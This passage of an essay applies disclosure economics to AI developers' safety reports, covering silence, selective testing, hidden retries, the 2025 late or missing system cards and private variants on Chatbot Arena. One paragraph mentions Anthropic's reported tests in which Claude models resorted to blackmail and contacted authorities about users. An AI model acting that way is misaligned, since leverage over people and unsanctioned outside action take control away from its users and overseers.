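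How harshly outsiders should judge a company's silence therefore depends on how much publishing would have hurt the company. Smith's slides distinguish good news that discourages a company's competitors from good news that helps them. A company with safeguards that rivals can't copy has good reason to advertise them. But publishing a cheap technique that anyone could adopt gives away an advantage, so a company may be most secretive about some of its best safety work.

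Publishing raises some developers' reputations and lowers others', but the average estimate stays at 0.5. If publishing costs 0.1, four in five developers do it, and the industry spends an average of 0.08 per developer. Smith points out that a firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Outsiders would then have less information, so a convention of silence may benefit AI companies but harm everyone who relies on their products.

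The cost of publishing can also fall over time, for example once a rival has discovered the same technique. Christina Zhu connects this to companies that report late in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides on the model. Suppose the cost is 0.3 when a model launches and 0.1 two months later, and developers think only about the present. Developers above 0.6 publish at launch, those between 0.2 and 0.6 publish late, and the rest never publish. Before reading any report, an observer should put the prompt developers at 0.8, the late ones at 0.4 and the silent ones at 0.1. In this example, a late report is a mildly bad sign, but much better than no report.

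### When there may be nothing to publish

A developer might also be silent because it has no results. Ronald Dye modelled this possibility in 1985, and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed it further. A developer with no results can't prove that it has none, so if a developer with bad results stays silent, outsiders can't tell the two apart.

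Suppose publishing is free but a developer has a test result only with probability p. Those with a result below some threshold t hide it. Outsiders put developers without a result at 0.5 on average, and those hiding a bad one at t/2. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the estimate after silence:

[(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and hiding it, so this estimate has to equal t. Solving for t gives:

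t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

The table shows what this implies. The threshold is also the estimate that outsiders should give a silent developer.

| Chance that a developer has a result | Silence threshold | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 0.057 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 0.019 |
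| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 0.003 |

When only half of developers have results, silence is weak evidence that a developer is hiding something, because most silent developers have nothing to hide. When nearly all have results, most of the silent ones are hiding something. A public commitment to test every model can therefore be useful even if it doesn't cover publishing, because outsiders who believe the developer will keep it have more reason to be suspicious when no results appear.

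Outsiders can also be too suspicious. In the first row, if observers have read about unravelling and rate every silent developer at 0, any developer with a result will publish it. Only developers with no result will then stay silent, and their average quality is 0.5. The observers' average squared error is 0.167, twice what it would be if they had learned nothing and rated every developer at 0.5.

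Later events can expose a developer that was hiding a result. Jung and Kwon describe how managers who are withholding mildly bad information may release it after investors learn bad news from another source. The release shows that things are less bad than investors fear, but it also reveals that the managers had the information earlier. In the first row of the table, a developer with a result of 0.3 keeps quiet because outsiders estimate 0.41 if it says nothing. If an accident with its model lowers that estimate to 0.2, the developer will want to publish the 0.3. Outsiders who see that the test took place months before the accident will know that the developer's silence can mean it is withholding a result.

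In this model, chance determines whether a developer has results, but real developers decide how much to test. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender who secretly chooses what to find out before reporting. If the sender can prove good news when it has some, the receiver learns everything the sender has learned. The sender still influences the receiver by choosing not to learn some things. Outsiders can therefore learn all of a developer's results through unravelling and still not know much, if the developer avoided the tests most likely to embarrass it.

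### When proof brings no reward

So far, developers have always gained from a higher estimate, but this is not true of everything an outsider might want to know. Suppose a regulator wants to require as much safety testing as possible. Only the developer knows the most it can afford to spend on testing, an amount between 0 and 1, and it will leave the market if the regulator demands more. A developer that proves it can afford 0.7 will have to spend 0.7, so it gains nothing from the proof.

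*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies situations like this one, including insurance and bargaining over policy. Its main result compares a sender that commits in advance to a rule for revealing information with one that discloses whatever suits it once it knows the facts. Almost any pair of average payoffs that the sender and receiver could reach with commitment is also possible in an equilibrium without it. This holds if the sender never gains from revealing everything, if there is always some worst case for the receiver to assume after a vague or unexpected message, and if some technical continuity conditions are met.

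Several outcomes are then possible in the regulator's case:

- *Every developer stays silent.* The regulator does best to demand 0.5, half the developers leave, and the average amount of testing is 0.25.
- *Developers reveal a broad band.* Each proves only that its budget is between 0.5 and 1, or between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on. The regulator demands the bottom of the band, nobody leaves, and the average rises to 0.33.
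- *Every developer reveals its exact budget.* The average is 0.5, and developers keep nothing.

All of these are equilibria as long as the regulator responds to an unexpected message by assuming the company has the largest budget consistent with that message. A company's silence about how much testing it could afford is therefore not by itself evidence that it could afford little. That inference depends on whether the company would have gained by proving it could afford a lot.

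### Silence from developers with good reputations

The best developers may also stay silent because they don't need to publish. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) call this *countersignalling*. In their model, middling senders go to the trouble of signalling to distinguish themselves from poor ones, while excellent senders rely on other information to show that they aren't poor. By not signalling, the excellent senders also distinguish themselves from the middling ones.

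Suppose there are equal numbers of poor, adequate and excellent developers, which a fully informed observer would rate at 0, 0.5 and 1. A safety certificate costs 0.1, and a poor developer can't obtain one. Independent researchers also assess each developer, and they praise all of the excellent ones, 30% of the adequate ones and none of the poor ones.

If only adequate developers buy the certificate, observers rate any developer that has it at 0.5, which leaves the developer with 0.4 after paying. An adequate developer without the certificate would have a 30% chance of praise. Observers would take it for excellent and rate it at 1 if it were praised, and would rate it at 0 otherwise. It would average 0.3, so it does better by buying the certificate. An excellent developer is certain of praise and gets 1 by staying silent, whereas the certificate would make it look only adequate.

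Countersignalling depends on outsiders having good independent information. A company may be famous because its products are popular, which is weak evidence of its safety work. If the researchers in the example praised poor developers as often as excellent ones, observers could no longer tell which of the silent developers were excellent. Outsiders have little such information about AI developers' internal work, so countersignalling is a doubtful excuse for a missing report.

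### How people interpret silence

Unravelling also requires readers to notice that something is missing and ask why. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information decides whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acts. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they had repeated feedback.

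A minority of trusting readers is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose publishing is free, every developer has a result, and 30% of readers rate a silent developer at 0.5 while the other, sceptical readers reason correctly. A developer that cares about its average rating will then stay silent if its quality is below 0.23. The sceptical readers rate silent developers at 0.115, which is their true average, so the trusting readers' rating is more than four times that average.

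Film releases provide similar evidence. Studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they withhold it, which the industry calls a *cold opening*. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) examines 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them. Critics later rated these films about 32 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the films they had seen in advance. Audiences could therefore have taken a studio's silence as a sign of a worse film.

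Audiences do not seem to have worked out what missing reviews meant. *To Review or Not to Review?*, an earlier article by the same economists (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012), compared 1,303 films and found that a cold opening, with no advance screening for critics, was associated with 10% to 30% more American box-office revenue. If audiences had understood the missing reviews, there should have been no such difference between films of similar quality. People who saw the films withheld from critics also tended to be disappointed, which suggests that they had expected something better.

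The comparison controls for differences such as budget, advertising and genre, but studios chose which films to withhold from critics. They may have picked films whose fans don't read reviews, in which case withholding them added no revenue. Brown and colleagues warn against treating the extra revenue as an effect of the cold opening, and note that a critically acclaimed film would probably not have earned more without early reviews. Still, a model in which many people stop after a step or two of reasoning fits audiences' choices better than one in which everyone reasons perfectly. Studios may have noticed this limited reasoning too, since the share of films they withheld rose from about 6% in 2000–2005 to 18% in 2006–2009.

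Regulators and insurers should be harder to fool than filmgoers because they have more time and more at stake, but they get less feedback. Filmgoers find out within hours whether a film was bad, while people who wrongly trust a silent AI developer may not find out for years, if ever. The laboratory results suggest that people learn to be sceptical from feedback, so observers of AI companies may have few chances to learn.

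### Safety research that stays inside companies

AI companies also do safety research they never publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post by a participant in the MATS research programme, lists possible reasons, with questions about them for current and former staff. Its author is confident that leading companies keep some safety research internal but is much less sure why, and thinks ordinary reasons probably explain most of what goes unpublished.

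One ordinary reason is that turning an internal result into a good paper takes weeks. Much useful work also consists of small engineering improvements that no one would think worth a paper. A company may withhold some findings about how models work because they might help rivals build more powerful ones, or hold back an early result because it could cause a false alarm. The post also mentions that future models trained on public writing about how AI systems misbehave might learn to behave that way.

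Legitimate reasons like these make silence weaker evidence of carelessness. Suppose all careful developers have evidence that would prove their care, careless ones have none, and security concerns prevent 40% of the careful ones from releasing it. With 100 developers of each type, 40 careful and 100 careless ones stay silent, so an observer should put the chance that a silent developer is careful at 29%. If security concerns prevent 80% of the careful ones from releasing it, the figure is 44%, close to the observer's starting estimate of 50%.

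The post calls withholding safety research for commercial gain "safety hoarding". A company might do this because it wants to be the only one with a safe product, or to be ready for strict regulation before its rivals. It might also keep quiet about a safety technique it considers too expensive to use, or a problem it can't solve, because publishing either would invite criticism.

Only some of these motives suggest poor safety work. A company that keeps a technique secret to stay ahead must have a useful technique, so its silence hides good news about its own models, even if the secrecy makes the rest of the industry less safe. But outsiders can't tell this company from one that is hiding an unsolved problem.

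Current and former OpenAI staff give different accounts of how much safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm, and that most of this work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said it published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both could be right, since they were describing different kinds of research. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish work that drew attention to existential risk. Gao acknowledged that he might be unusually able to ignore such pressure.

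A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the post's author that it was much harder to publish about a problem without also publishing a solution. If that is generally true, outsiders will see a disproportionate number of solved problems, and what a company leaves out will be worse on average than what it publishes.

For Google DeepMind, the post relies on reporting by the *Financial Times* in April 2025. The newspaper described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told it that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer system, in which teams weigh the value of publishing against the effort. One of them, speaking in late 2023, said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when that hurt it commercially, though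 it did not publish everything.

These accounts are few, several are anonymous, and people who still work at a company may be reluctant to criticise it. They are good evidence that unpublished safety research exists, but weak evidence about how much there is or how the companies compare. The post suggests a more systematic test, comparing how often companies publish safety papers and other papers over time.

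Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and assume that silent companies are doing more than they are. The post warns that independent researchers may neglect an obvious problem because they expect the companies to be working on it already. Those researchers would have no more evidence for their assumption than someone who takes silence as a sign of guilt.

Companies that publish bad news may suffer for it. A commenter on the post recalled critical press coverage after Anthropic reported that its Claude models had, in tests, resorted to blackmail and contacted the authorities about users' wrongdoing. Another replied that Anthropic seemed to present some of this behaviour as a desirable feature, and the post's author quoted Anthropic's report, which called the behaviour concerning. Whoever was right, a company that expects readers to blame it for a problem its rivals may share has a reason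 not to publish. In the model of costly disclosure, this raises c, so developers with better safety work also stay silent.

### The late and missing reports of 2025

A *system card* is the report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Leading companies had regularly published them, so outsiders noticed when some were missing in 2025. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025 and published one in August.

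Google and OpenAI had promised the White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". Transformer notes a dispute about whether the reports had to come out at the same time as the models, so Google may have technically kept its promise.

In Google's case, Transformer says it was unclear for weeks whether the company had done any safety testing, or whether the model had dangerous abilities. The silence showed that Google was willing to let people use its model before outsiders could examine the safety results. That matters more as models become more dangerous, and Google itself was warning at about this time that Gemini might soon reach a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. The eventual report showed that Google had tested the model, so outsiders would have been wrong to infer from the silence that it hadn't. They also couldn't infer that the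 results were bad, because a company in a hurry might delay a reassuring report as readily as a worrying one.

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need its own system card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. The White House promise covered only "significant" releases, which leaves room for such exceptions. If a company skips the report for every model below a certain level of ability, outsiders can infer almost nothing about the test results from a missing one. But OpenAI decided where that level was, and outsiders had no system card to check its judgement against. They did learn that they could not count on a report for every major product.

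xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so the gap after Grok 4's launch did not break that promise. During that gap, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had good results it had not yet written up, bad results, or none. In Dye's model a developer without results is innocent. A company that sells a powerful model without testing it is not, because testing is part of the safety work it should do. An observer who wanted to know whether xAI was careful could therefore hold the silence against it without knowing whether bad results or missing tests lay behind it. Someone who wanted to know whether Grok 4 was dangerous could conclude much less, because an untested model may turn out to be harmless.

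Some invented rates show how much it can matter whether a missing report eventually appears. Suppose that 20 out of 100 careful developers and 40 out of 100 careless ones launch a model without a report, and that 15 of those 20 careful developers and 20 of those 40 careless ones publish it later. An observer who initially gave a developer a 50% chance of being careful should lower that estimate to 33% if there is no report on launch day. If the report arrives late, the estimate should rise to 43%, even before the observer reads it. If it never arrives, the estimate should fall to 20%.

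## Selective testing and reporting

A developer can mislead readers of its safety report without writing anything false, by choosing which tests to run or which true results to publish. This *selective reporting* can be harder to notice than publishing no report at all, because readers can see when a report is missing but can't tell from a report of five good results whether the developer ran five tests or fifty.

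### Choosing the test

Tests measure a model rather than its developer, so suppose a model is either safe or unsafe. A regulator initially thinks it has a 30% chance of being safe and will approve it if that estimate reaches 50%. The developer doesn't know whether the model is safe either, but it chooses the test and must publish the result.

Without a test, the regulator would refuse the model. With a perfect test, the developer would win approval 30% of the time. It can do better with a lenient test that passes every safe model and three in seven unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones then pass. A model that passes is 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for the regulator to approve it, so the developer wins approval 60% of the time. The regulator approves these models even though it knows how lenient the test is and why the developer chose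 it.

The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which uses the example of a prosecutor choosing how to investigate a defendant. As with cheap talk, the regulator's beliefs must average to the 30% it started with, but the developer can choose how to spread them. Here the regulator's belief ends up at 50% six times in ten and at 0% the other four. The developer gains because approval depends on a threshold, and every pass raises the regulator's belief exactly to that threshold. If the developer's reward were proportional to the regulator's belief, its average reward would be the same whichever test it chose, because the average belief would still be 30%.

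The lenient test gives the regulator some information, reducing its average squared error from 0.21 to 0.15, but it doesn't improve the regulator's decisions. If the regulator refused every model, it would decide correctly on 70 of every 100. If it follows the test, it decides correctly on the 40 it refuses and 30 of the 60 it approves, which also makes 70.

A regulator can improve on this by raising its standard. In each row of the table, the developer picks the most lenient test that still meets that standard.

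| Belief needed for approval | Unsafe models that pass | Models approved | Correct decisions | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 70% | 0.150 |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 90% | 0.075 |
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 97% | 0.030 |

The higher standards work only if the developer expects the regulator to stick to them, even when the regulator would rather approve a model that is 60% likely to be safe. It must also be possible to build a test that strict.

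The developer in this example must publish its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the developer can withhold the result, as long as the regulator knows which test it ran and the developer can't fake anything, because the regulator can then treat silence as a failed test. They point to medicine as a field that comes close to meeting these conditions. Major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone.

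In Shishkin's (2023) *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, the sender designs the test and, as in Dye's model, silence may mean that there is no result. If tests often fail to produce a result, the sender's best choice is a test that shows only whether quality is above or below a threshold. A developer may therefore report only passes and fails because that format serves its interests, though a pass mark is also a convenient way to summarise a test.

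### Repeating a test in private

A developer can also run the same test several times. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. One pass then favours safety by 4.5 to 1, and an observer who started at even odds should become 82% confident that the model is safe.

Now suppose the developer can try up to five times in private and report only a pass. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once. An unsafe one fails all five times with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so 67% of unsafe models also have a pass to report. The ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1, and the observer's confidence that the model is safe should rise only to 60%.

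The table shows how the number of tries affects what two observers infer. One knows how many tries the developer had, and the other assumes there was only one. Both take the lack of a reported pass as a sign that the model failed.

| Tries | Unsafe models with a pass to report | Strength of a reported pass | Correct belief after a pass | Squared error if the observer knows the number of tries | Squared error if the observer assumes one try |
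|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.75 to 1 | 73% | 0.137 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 0.201 | 0.244 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 to 1 | 53% | 0.236 | 0.316 |

The observer who knows the number of tries stays calibrated but learns less from the test as that number rises. With ten tries, the observer who assumes there was only one would do better to ignore the test and stay at 50%, which gives an error of 0.25.

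If the developer published all five results, the error would be only 0.022. Suppose a model passes once and fails four times. An unsafe model is about 900 times as likely as a safe one to produce that record, but a reader who sees only the pass and assumes the model was tested once will think it is 82% likely to be safe.

These figures assume that each try is independent. A model that always answers the same questions in the same way will get the same result on each try, so its developer would have to change something between tries, such as the wording of the questions or the model version.

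A selected test score can be more informative than a single unselected one if readers know how it was selected. Suppose a test score equals the model's true quality plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of five scores is on average 1.16 points too high, but it varies less than a single score does. A reader who knows it is the best of five can subtract 1.16, which gives an average squared error of 0.45, compared with 1 for a single unselected score. A reader who takes the best score at face value has an error of 1.80, and one who sees all five can average them and reduce the error to 0.20. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, work out which kinds of noise, including normal noise, have this property. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, finds that hidden testing of a product's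 safety can sometimes leave both the tester and the decision-maker better off than open testing. The harm comes mostly from readers not knowing that a score was selected, or how many it was selected from.

### When readers suspect hidden tests

A sensible regulator will suspect that a developer has run tests it hasn't mentioned. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that runs one test in public and may then run more in private and publish only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many extra tests the sender can run.

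If the receiver knew the maximum number of extra tests the developer could run, hidden tests would do no harm. A developer limited to five extra tests could prove it was hiding nothing by publishing five results. It could even use tests that reveal nothing about the model, since they would only need to count towards the limit.

When the number is unknown, the effect depends on what the developer could still gain. Suppose the regulator can refuse a model, allow a limited release or allow a full release, which are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the developer. The regulator allows a limited release if the model is at least one-third likely to be safe, and a full release if it is at least two-thirds likely. It again starts out believing that the model is 30% likely to be safe. If hidden tests were impossible, the developer would choose a public test that, out of 100 models, all 30 safe ones and 60 of the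 70 unsafe ones would pass. One in three of the models that pass is safe, so the regulator allows a limited release for all 90.

Suppose instead that half of all developers can privately run one more test that shows for certain whether their model is safe. They will publish the result if it proves the model is safe, because that gets them a full release, and hide it otherwise. Of the 90 models that passed, 15 now have published proof of safety. Only 15 (20%) of the other 75 are safe, so the regulator refuses all 75.

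The developer can avoid this by starting with a stricter public test that only 15 unsafe models pass. Two-thirds of the 45 models that pass are then safe, which is enough for a full release, and a hidden test can't improve on that. Because the regulator's suspicion forces the developer to reveal more, the regulator's average squared error is 0.10, down from 0.20 if hidden tests were impossible, and the developer gets 1.35 on average, down from 1.8.

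When approval is a simple yes or no, suspicion about hidden tests may make no difference. In the earlier example, a developer whose model passes the lenient public test already has approval, and a model that fails is certainly unsafe, so no further test could get it approved. A hidden test would help neither developer, and the public test can still lead to approval 60% of the time.

At the other extreme, the regulator may believe that a developer could always be hiding one more result, however many it publishes. Dai and colleagues show that in that case, one possible equilibrium is that the regulator assumes the worst about anything the developer hasn't proved, and the developer reveals everything in its first test.

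*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) removes the public test, so all testing is private. In its example, the regulator initially thinks the model is 50% likely to be safe, and approves it if that probability reaches 75%. Suppose the developer has a 50% chance of being able to run only one test, a 25% chance of two, a 12.5% chance of three, and so on. It picks a test that safe models always pass and unsafe models pass 20% of the time, repeats it as often as it can, and publishes a pass if it gets one.

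After retries, a third of unsafe models pass. Taken at face value, a pass would imply an 83% chance that the model is safe, but a regulator that allows for retries puts the chance at 75% and approves the model. The developer could have achieved the same result with a single public test that a third of unsafe models pass. Because the regulator discounts a pass, the developer has to use a stricter test, and the two effects cancel out. The regulator ends up as well informed as it would be under the public test that suits the developer best, with an average squared error of 0.125.

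This is consistent with the table of retries, where the test was fixed and the developer couldn't offset the regulator's doubts by choosing a harder one. A field without any hard tests is closer to the case in the table. Arieli and Stewart also assume that the developer can always run at least one test. If some developers can't run any, the result fails in this example, because the regulator has to refuse every silent developer, including some with safe models.

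Their main result also allows the regulator to disregard evidence it didn't expect, including proof that a model is safe. Dai and colleagues rule this out, which is why hidden tests leave the developer in their model worse off when a limited release is possible. Few real regulators would ignore proof of safety, so Dai and colleagues' assumption seems closer to practice. When approval is a simple yes or no, the developer in both models can do as well as if it had committed to a single public test.

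### How well people allow for selection

Both models assume a regulator that reasons perfectly and knows how much hidden testing to expect. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with receivers closer to ordinary readers. A sender chose which pieces of true evidence to show a receiver from a larger pool. Choosing which evidence to show often caused more distortion than withholding evidence. Some receivers did not fully account for the sender's selection, although a minority of senders revealed more than theory predicts.

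Another experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, compared senders who could disclose one attribute with senders who could disclose two. Senders revealed more unfavourable information when they had two attributes to disclose, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anyone who revealed one and hid the other. But receivers were no more suspicious than when there was only one attribute. A safety report might cover biological weapons in detail and leave out cyberattacks. If its readers behave like these receivers, they won't ask why the developer covered only one of them.

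### Taking more risk because failures can stay hidden

*Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) uses a simple example to show that the ability to hide bad results can also change what a developer does. Suppose a developer can protect its model with an established method, which gives a safety level of 4, or an experimental one, which is equally likely to give 6 or 0. The established method is better on average, by 4 to 3. Outsiders can't see which method the developer chose. The developer has a 40% chance of obtaining proof of the result, which it can publish or hide, and it cares only about how safe outsiders think the model is.

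If outsiders expect the established method, they will rate a silent developer at 4. A developer that secretly switches to the experimental method can publish a 6 if it proves one and say nothing otherwise, so it averages 4.4. This gives the developer a reason to switch. Outsiders who understand this will expect the switch and rate a silent developer at 2.25, which is correct on average. The developer's average rating is then 3, and it would have been better off with no control over what outsiders learned.

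Outsiders who reason correctly in this example aren't fooled, but the model is less safe on average than it could have been. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that such a developer can lose up to about half of the best payoff available to it. They also find that when projects differ in how much evidence they produce, an agent favours those more likely to produce evidence it can show. A developer might therefore prefer safety work that produces good numbers to more useful work whose results are hard to demonstrate.

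These effects should be weaker for a developer that will also be harmed if its model turns out to be unsafe. They also depend on who else can publish. If a critic with an interest in bad news is more likely than the developer to have evidence, the developer becomes too cautious, because any failure will probably become public and a success may not. When the two are equally likely to have evidence, the developer chooses the better method.

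### Precedents from other industries

Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe how AI companies might control information about risk. They list four practices:

- *Generation:* influencing what research people do and how they do it.
- *Visibility:* controlling who sees the results, inside and outside the company.
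- *Perceived credibility:* shaping how far people trust evidence of risk and how they interpret it.
- *Acknowledgement:* avoiding or limiting any recognition that a risk exists.

The lenient test is an example of the first practice, and the unreported retries are an example of the second. The other two affect how people treat evidence that already exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding even though evidence of harm was available, and concludes that transparency alone is not enough.

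The pharmaceutical industry shows that companies can still report selectively under strict rules. Dai and colleagues give two examples involving drugs already on sale. Merck delayed releasing data from trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and GSK, according to legal filings, concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers. Dai and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis that found only 40.9% of American trials legally required to report results did so within the one-year deadline.

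These precedents show what companies have done when they controlled the evidence about their own products, but not how often AI companies do the same. Ezell and Bucknall claim that AI companies may have incentives to do so. The best-documented case in AI shows the same mechanism, though it concerns a test of how much people like a model's answers, which has little to do with safety.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

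Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's score on a leaderboard that the industry follows closely. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested several versions of a model there before publishing the score of one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. According to the paper's conference version, the company with 27 private versions then made one model public, which ranked second.

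Singh and colleagues also submitted models of their own to the leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that could publish only the better score would have gained several places each time, and in the first case the gain would have been entirely due to chance.

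Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. This is correct, so the experiment doesn't show that Arena's scoring is faulty. But a company exploits this random variation when it picks its best score. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

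Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena objected more strongly to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by 100 points, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the amount of variation between models arbitrarily. Their paper also describes this simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The smaller estimates are more believable, though even 11 points could matter between closely ranked models.

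The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy that only a few companies knew about. Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies the paper criticised, and Arena was defending its own product. It mattered more to people reading the leaderboard that published scores didn't show how many versions a developer had tried.

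Arena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model, which benefits users. This is true if the company releases the version that earned the score, but Singh and colleagues noted that nothing guaranteed it would.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If a company then releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. These new votes can correct for luck, because a version that was lucky in private testing will not usually be lucky again. Arena has not adopted the main recommendation of Singh and colleagues, to publish every score, including those of private versions.

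Safety tests often lack this correction. A leaderboard gets new votes every day, but a company may run a test for dangerous abilities in-house and never repeat it after release. The company also has the opposite incentive, because it wants the model to do badly on such a test. If it tries several ways of drawing out a dangerous ability and reports only the least successful, the model will look safer than it is.

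### What a report needs to state

Readers can correct for selection if they know what the developer selected from. The developer should therefore report which tests it planned, which it ran and which it dropped, and why it dropped each one. For each test, it should state how many times it ran the test, on which versions of the model, and whether it set the pass mark before seeing any results. It should also state whether the version it tested is the one it released.

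In the example with five tries, a reader who assumes there was only one has an error of 0.244. Stating the number of tries would reduce that error to 0.201, and publishing all five results would reduce it to 0.022. Readers can use the number alone to judge how much to discount a pass, but the failed tries contain most of the information.

Some of those failures will have innocent explanations. A developer might drop a test because the software crashed or because the answer key turned out to be wrong. A careful developer that runs many tests will have more dropped tests to explain than a careless one that runs few, so readers who treat every dropped test as a cover-up will penalise the more careful one. A developer's reasons for dropping a test are most useful when it has written down in advance what would count as a faulty test.

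A developer that reports only selected results can also understate how many tests it ran. Registering tests beforehand makes this harder, as it does in medicine, but the late trial results show that registration also needs enforcement. An outside organisation that runs a test already knows how many times each company has taken it. Arena, for example, could publish the number of private versions behind every score on its leaderboard without asking the developers for anything.

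## Scorecards and other indirect evidence

Outsiders can look beyond what a developer tells them to things it does for other reasons, such as hiring. They can also consult a *scorecard*, an outside body's published rating of developers' safety or transparency.

### Signals and indices

In a 1970 book on how states judge one another, the political scientist Robert Jervis separated two kinds of evidence about what an actor will do. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, describes them as signals, which an actor can easily send to convey its intentions, and indices, which are too hard to fake or inherent to the actor. Observers trust an index because they believe it is tied to what they want to know.

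Snyder adds that scholars now usually call the two "cheap talk" and "costly signals", but the match is imperfect. A job advert costs almost nothing, yet outsiders can learn a lot from one about a developer that publishes no safety reports. If the company wants ten engineers who can test whether a model can break into computer networks, it has to say so, or the wrong people will apply. Research papers show who works on safety and on what, although companies keep some of their safety research unpublished. The share of computing power that a developer uses for safety tests would be even more informative, because the developer could have used that power to build its next model.

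Suppose 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones advertise several safety jobs each year. An observer who sees the adverts should be 80% confident that the developer is careful, and one who sees none should be 20% confident. Their average squared error is 0.16, much lower than the 0.245 that observers could achieve from safety reports in the secretive industry described earlier.

Now suppose insurers start counting the adverts and developers find out. Careless developers can advertise jobs they never fill, so 70% of them now advertise. An advert should now raise the observer's confidence only to 53%. An observer who hasn't noticed the change and still says 80% or 20% has an average squared error of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from ignoring adverts. Observers could instead count the people who join, which is more expensive to fake, but a company can still give the title "safety engineer"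 to someone who does other work.

### How gaming muddles a score

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies what happens when people know they are being judged by their behaviour and some are better than others at gaming those judgements. Suppose developers differ in the true quality of their safety work, q, and in their skill at gaming, g, and that the two are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1 across developers. Outsiders see only a score, which equals q plus whatever the developer adds by gaming.

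Adding z points costs a developer z² ÷ 2g, so skilled gamers can inflate their scores more cheaply. Observers raise their estimate of a developer's quality by b for every extra point of score, and the developer values each point of that estimate at s, the *stake*. Adding z points therefore earns it s × b × z. The developer keeps adding until one more point would cost as much as it earns, which happens when z ÷ g = sb, or z = sbg. Its score is then:

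score = q + sbg

Quality contributes 1 to the variance of this score and gaming contributes s²b², so the share that reflects quality is 1 ÷ (1 + s²b²). This share is also the best value for b. If only half of the variation in scores comes from quality, observers should treat a one-point lead in score as a half-point lead in quality. So b = 1 ÷ (1 + s²b²), which rearranges to:

b(1 + s²b²) = 1

When nothing is at stake, b is 1 and the score reveals quality exactly. At a stake of 1, b falls to 0.68. At a stake of 2, it falls to 0.5, and half of the variation in scores reflects how good developers are at gaming them.

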